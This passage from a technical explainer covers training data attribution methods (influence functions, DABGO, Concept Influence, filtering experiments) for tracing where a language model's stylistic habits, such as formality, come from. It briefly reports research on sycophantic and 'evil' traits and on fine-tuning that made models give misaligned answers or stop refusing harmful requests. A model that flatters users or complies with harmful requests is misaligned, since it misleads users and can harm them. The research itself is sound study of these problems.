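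The user sees the answer with the matching spans highlighted, next to the documents that contain them. In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. OLMo may have learned the phrase there or from other documents, or it may have put common words together in a common order. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the matches as causes.

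The second step makes the tool particularly unsuitable for studying formality, which requires examining the choice between "it is not" and "it isn't". Suppose "it", "is" and "not" make up 1%, 1% and 0.5% of all tokens. The product of their frequencies is 5 in 10 million, while for three words that each occur once in 100,000 tokens it is 1 in a million billion. The tool would keep the rare words and drop "it is not".

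Stock phrases are more likely to survive this step. Comparing how often such a phrase occurs in the pretraining and post-training data would show where the model could have learned it. Frequency can still be misleading, since lighthouses and clockmakers are common in tuned models' stories but rare in OLMo's training data.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what would happen if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z for a model with parameters θ, and suppose that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over N examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises:

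(1/N) Σ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra term adds a gradient of ε∇L(z), so the parameters have to move until the total is zero again. If they move by a small amount Δθ, the gradient of the average loss changes by about HΔθ. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. Setting HΔθ + ε∇L(z) to zero gives:

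Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Finally, choose a behaviour f(θ) that varies smoothly with the parameters. It changes by about ∇f · Δθ, and dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

A positive score means that extra weight on z would increase f. Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −I(z)/N. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* and point out that f can be any differentiable quantity, so it can measure style as well as loss.

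A simple invented example is a model with one parameter that only chooses between "do not" and "don't". Of its 100 training examples, 60 use "do not" and 40 use "don't". If f is the log-odds of "do not", then f is ln(60/40), or 0.405, after training. The Hessian is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the gradient for a "don't" example is 0.6, so the influence of that example is −0.6/0.24 = −2.5. Deleting it should therefore raise f by 2.5/100 = 0.025. The true change, from ln(60/40) to ln(60/39), is 0.0253.

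The estimate gets worse for large groups. For removing all 40 "don't" examples, the predicted rise is 40 × 0.025 = 1.0, which would leave "don't" with a probability of about 20%. But a model trained only on "do not" would learn never to write "don't". A blocklist also removes every document containing a word, so adding up the scores of individual documents could badly underestimate its effect.

Nobody can invert the Hessian of a language model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. EK-FAC does this layer by layer, TrackStar works with compressed gradients, and the simplest methods leave the Hessian out and compare gradients directly. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, which it rarely does. Bae, Ng and colleagues note in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that in linear models, influence estimates closely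 match the effect of retraining without an example, but in neural networks the match is often poor.

### Aiming the estimate at formality

To study formality, a researcher can write the same content in two ways, such as "I do not know whether they are open" and "I don't know if they're open", and define:

f(θ) = log p(formal version) − log p(informal version)

A training document's influence on this difference equals its influence on the formal version minus its influence on the informal one. A document about opening hours probably makes both versions more likely, so most of its effect cancels. A document that favours only the formal version keeps a positive score. Averaging over several hundred pairs on different topics would stop one phrase from dominating the scores. The two versions should also be similar in length, because a document that makes every token slightly more likely would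 otherwise favour the longer one.

The nearest published test concerns grammar. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and ranked training sentences by the difference in their influence on the two sentences in each pair. For each of four grammatical phenomena, they trained GPT-2-style models with and without all the training sentences that contained it, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, to check that the models had learned the phenomenon from those sentences. The sentences that three attribution methods ranked highest were relevant on average, but some did not contain the phenomenon.

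Formality would be a harder test because the design requires a property that particular examples have and a program can filter out, such as containing the word "himself". Nearly every document is formal to some degree, so there is no clearly defined set to remove, and a model may learn formality from very many documents combined.

Influence scores can also reflect shared words rather than shared style, especially in small models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that token overlap accounts for much of the influence in small models, the kind that *Under the Influence* tested. A recipe could then score high for formality because it says "do not stir". To check for this, a researcher could rank documents using pairs of texts that differ only in contractions, then count nominalisations in the highest-ranked documents. If those documents had no more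 nominalisations than average, the ranking would reflect shared words rather than a formal register.

### Training on the output instead

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reversed the direction of the estimate. If training on a passage makes an output more likely, then training on the output should make the passage more likely too. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of a trained model. It trains one copy for ten steps to make the output more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. Each training passage then gets a score:

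score = |loss under one copy − loss under the other|

Passages with high scores are the presumed sources of the output. Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a passage made the output more likely or less likely.

To study style, the researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly old literature. They used a second model, trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts, for tests of facts. They prompted the Gutenberg model with the first full sentence of an unseen passage from each author, then traced the model's continuation to training documents.

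Their main measure, the tail-patch score, takes the k highest-ranked passages, trains the original model on them for one step, and records the percentage by which the output's probability changes in either direction. They compared DABGO with BM25, TrackStar, Gecko (which represents the meaning of each text as a vector and retrieves the nearest ones) and a random choice of passages. The Gutenberg results include these:

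| Method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.9 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 75.7 | 95.0 | 103.0 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 61.7 | 50.8 | 56.2 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 127.5 | 177.7 | 215.8 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 98.3 | 258.6 | 355.1 | 470.7 |

DABGO did better than Gecko with five passages and with ten or more, but worse with one, three or seven. Berdoz and colleagues take DABGO's growing lead as a sign that stylistic influence comes from many passages together.

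Random passages scored surprisingly high in the Gutenberg experiment, compared with only 1.6 to 8.9 on Wikipedia. One likely reason is that the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If a step made each token of a 100-token continuation 0.36% more likely, the whole continuation would become 43% more likely. Any passage from an old book may also push such a small model slightly toward the prose of old books. TrackStar's scores are close to the random scores at most values of k, so the experiment gives little evidence that TrackStar found anything relevant to style.

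Compounding also exaggerates DABGO's lead. At k = 20, its score is 11 times the random score. But for a 100-token output, a rise of 470.7% corresponds to about 1.8% per token, which is five times the random score's 0.36%. A few outputs with large rises could also dominate the average, because a probability can't fall by more than 100% but can rise by far more. Gecko's score falls from 291.4 at k = 7 to 215.8 at k = 10, then rises to 312.4 at k = 15, which suggests the scores are quite noisy.

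The tail-patch score may also favour DABGO because it measures nearly the same quantity that DABGO uses to select passages. DABGO selects passages whose loss changes when the model trains on the output, and the score measures how much the output changes when the model trains on the passages. For small training steps, both depend mainly on how similar the passage's gradient is to the output's.

Retraining gives a more independent check. For four outputs of the Gutenberg model, Berdoz and colleagues deleted the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages (0.1% to 0.6% of the training set) and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting DABGO's passages raised the loss on the output more than deleting those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This is better evidence than the tail-patch scores because it measures the counterfactual that attribution methods try to estimate. However, the test covered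 only four outputs, and some of the deleted text could have stayed in the corpus because the training passages overlapped. Each passage was 256 tokens long and a new one began every 128 tokens, so each shared half its text with each of its neighbours.

None of these tests isolates style, because nobody knows which passages gave the model its style. Berdoz and colleagues used authorship as a rough guide. When they prompted the model with a sentence from *His Sombre Rivals*, a novel by Edward P. Roe, it continued with a confused first-person account of a battle, including the phrase "the enemy had given me a roar of fare". DABGO and Gecko each ranked a first-person battle scene from the same novel highest. The match could equally be due to Roe's style or to the subject. The words that contributed most to DABGO's score included "I", which might reflect style, and "flag" and "bullets", which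 reflect the subject.

Planting a known source in the training data would help test methods for tracing style. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) did this for facts. They wrote 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles and trained models on them, so they knew which article supported each answer. They designed the articles to make word matching less useful, and conclude that a test has to separate real support from resemblance in topic or wording. A researcher could do the same for style by giving a random tenth of a corpus an invented habit, such as putting the date at the end of every sentence that has one. When the model shows the habit, a good method should rank those documents above others on the same topics.

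Even with such a test, DABGO would be hard to use on a large model because it needs two passes over the whole training corpus for every output. Berdoz and colleagues consider this impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Attributing a direction inside the model

Any particular output has a topic as well as a style, so a ranking of its sources mixes the two. Concept Influence avoids starting from the wording of an output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, first find a vector v in the activations of one layer that represents a trait. For formality, a researcher could subtract the average activation on informal paraphrases from the average on formal ones. The behaviour in the influence formula then becomes:

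f(θ) = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the layer's activation on a test input x. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the score estimates how much each training example pushes the model toward the trait. The vector reflects every difference between the two sets of texts, so the paraphrases would again need to match in topic and length.

Kowal and colleagues mention stylistic traits as a possible use of Concept Influence, but they tested it on "evil" and sycophantic behaviour. They fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, then removed the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again. For the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

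They also derived two cheaper scores that need no Hessian:

projection difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

vector filter = v · a(training answer)

Suppose a training answer scores 0.9 for formality and the model's own answer to the same question scores 0.8. The vector filter gives the training answer 0.9, but the projection difference is only 0.1, because the model already writes almost as formally. Another training answer might score 0.5 where the model's own answer scores 0.1, a projection difference of 0.4. The vector filter ranks the second training answer lower, although the model has more to learn from it.

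Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of incorrect math, where the harmful examples had little obvious connection with the trait. But it did best on OpenAssistant's real conversations. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score (67) as fine-tuning on all of them, with an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3.

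The vector filter measures how closely a document resembles a trait, but doesn't estimate what training on that document would do. Removing examples based on the ranking and fine-tuning again tests whether those examples cause the trait, but only as a group.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

An influence score predicts how a model's behaviour will change if a training example's weight changes. Luo and colleagues tested this in supervised fine-tuning of four models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the training examples by influence on abstention, then fine-tuned again after deleting the top and bottom 2.5%, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers. They did the same to random examples for comparison.

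Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as attempted answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. The scores below come from HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are safer. The unmodified model scored 0.841. The examples chosen by influence were expected to make the model refuse more often.

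| Change to the examples | Chosen by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

If the influence scores were accurate, doubling the weight of these examples should have raised the safety score, but the score fell. Deleting them lowered the score less than deleting random examples did. Rewriting them to comply lowered the score sharply, but rewriting random examples produced about half of that drop, so that half came from the new answers rather than the choice of examples.

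Rewriting a training example removes what it originally taught, as deletion does, but also teaches the model something new, so a large effect from rewriting can't show that the original text caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues' results are therefore encouraging for someone who wants to change a model's habits, but much less so for someone who wants to trace their source.

Deletion has also worked poorly for stylistic habits. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples. For each of several habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid, they scored the examples with methods including EK-FAC, a probe on the model's activations and a language model judge. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and fine-tuned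 again.

Removing these examples generally changed the habits no more than removing random ones, with refusal as the main exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model produce this combination less often.

The methods did better when the source was obvious. In a control experiment, half of the 12,000 training examples gave risky financial advice, which made 18.7% of the model's answers to other questions misaligned. Removing the 6,000 examples ranked highest by the judge lowered this to 0%, and removing those ranked highest by the probe lowered it to 2.7%. Removing those ranked highest by EK-FAC lowered it only to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% for a random 6,000. Bad rankings alone therefore probably don't explain the failures on style.

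Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant's persona. The last stage of its pretraining included instructions and reasoning written for assistants. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out the habits, though some less strongly. If they are right, this is another case of overdetermination, because almost any fine-tuning examples could bring out the persona, so no small group of them would be necessary.

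Rosser and Lee's experiments used a shortened form of fine-tuning on about 1% of the original examples, and at least one result is disputed. They found that removing the bold markers from training examples did not make the model use bold less often. A commenter on their post reported that a quick replication did reduce the use of bold, and said the original test had changed only the coding examples.

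### Disagreement between methods

If attribution methods ranked documents similarly, a researcher could choose the one that needs the least compute. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 random training documents per model.

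Methods of different kinds mostly disagreed. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings had a negligible correlation. The researchers also tested whether the scores from one method could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it passed 65% only when one used shared words and the other used embeddings.

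Even these accuracies may overstate the agreement. The test fits a separate weight for each output, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked the documents in exactly the reverse order would count as a perfect predictor. The direction matters for attribution because a reversed ranking for formality would list the most informal documents first.

Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents that each method rated as similar. BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates, such as instructions to adopt a persona. Methods based on gradients, activations or embeddings more often grouped documents by the kind of response, for example putting refusals with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. Grouping by kind of response seems more useful for studying style, because a hedged answer about medicine and one about law share few words. But they did not measure which method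 was right, and methods that gave similar results could share the same error.

### Documents the model never saw

Attribution methods normally rank the documents a model trained on. If a model is formal because a filter removed informal text, the ranking omits the documents whose removal made it formal.

In the example with "do not" and "don't", suppose a filter removes 30 of the 40 "don't" examples. The model now trains on 60 examples of "do not" and 10 of "don't", and the log-odds of "do not" rise from 0.41 to 1.79. An influence function applied to this model gives all 60 "do not" examples positive scores, so they appear to be the source of its formality, even though the same 60 examples were in the corpus before filtering, when the model was less formal. The only sign of the filter is that each remaining "don't" example now has an influence of −7 instead of −2.5, meaning the model has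 become more sensitive to informal text. If the filter had removed all 40, there would be no "don't" examples left to show this change.

One remedy is to score the removed documents as if the developer had added them. The influence formula uses only the gradient of the loss on a document, which a researcher can calculate whether or not the model trained on that document. I(z)/N estimates how much f would change if the developer added z to a corpus of N documents. In the example, the estimated change in log-odds from restoring one "don't" is −7/70, or −0.10, and the true change is −0.095.

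The estimate is again much worse for the whole group. The scores of the 30 removed examples add up to a predicted change of −3.0, but the true change is −1.39 because each restored example reduces the effect of the next. Estimating the effect of deleting the same 30 from the unfiltered model gives 0.75, which is too small. A researcher could instead restore the documents in batches, training a little on each batch and recalculating the scores before adding the next.

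The vector filter can also score removed documents, since it only requires running the model on them. The tail-patch procedure could score them by taking one training step on a batch of removed documents and measuring the change in the log-probability difference between formal and informal paraphrases. Unlike Berdoz and colleagues' version, this procedure should keep the sign of the change.

For a real corpus, the researcher would need the discarded documents, as an auditor does, and would have to allow for several complications:

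- A developer who filters a corpus usually fills the space with other text. The effect of the filter is then the score of the removed documents minus the score of those that replaced them.
- A model tends to predict unfamiliar text badly, which can produce large gradients. A removed page might get an extreme score because of its odd spelling or formatting, whatever its register.
- Scores from a base model estimate the effect before post-training, which may remove the difference or even reverse it.

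Researchers would need to validate the method before relying on it. Sindlinger and colleagues have released models that allow an easy first test, because some of them were trained on a corpus from which a particular grammatical phenomenon had been removed. A researcher could mix the removed sentences with unrelated ones and score them all using a model trained on neither. If the method works, the removed sentences should rank higher. The matching model that was trained on the removed sentences shows their actual effect.

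For formality, the researcher could sort a filter's discarded documents into groups, such as forum posts, medical pages and song lyrics, and predict the effect of restoring each group. The researcher could then pretrain small models, each with one group restored, using the same number of tokens and several seeds, and compare the measured changes with the predictions. One group should be a random sample of the discarded documents. Another should contain text that is hard to predict but irrelevant to formality, such as lists of product codes, to check that text doesn't score highly just because it is unfamiliar. The researcher should also count contractions and other features in text the models write, since a change in the probability of prepared sentences may not carry over to ordinary output.

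Rosser and Lee have done something similar for refusal. Fine-tuning a model only on coding problems did not make it refuse more often, but it refused more often after they added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top quarter for refusal. Adding the same number of random examples instead would show how much of the increase was due to the ranking. If predictions for stylistic features also proved correct in small models, researchers could use them to decide which discarded documents to restore when training a larger model, which they could pretrain only a few times.
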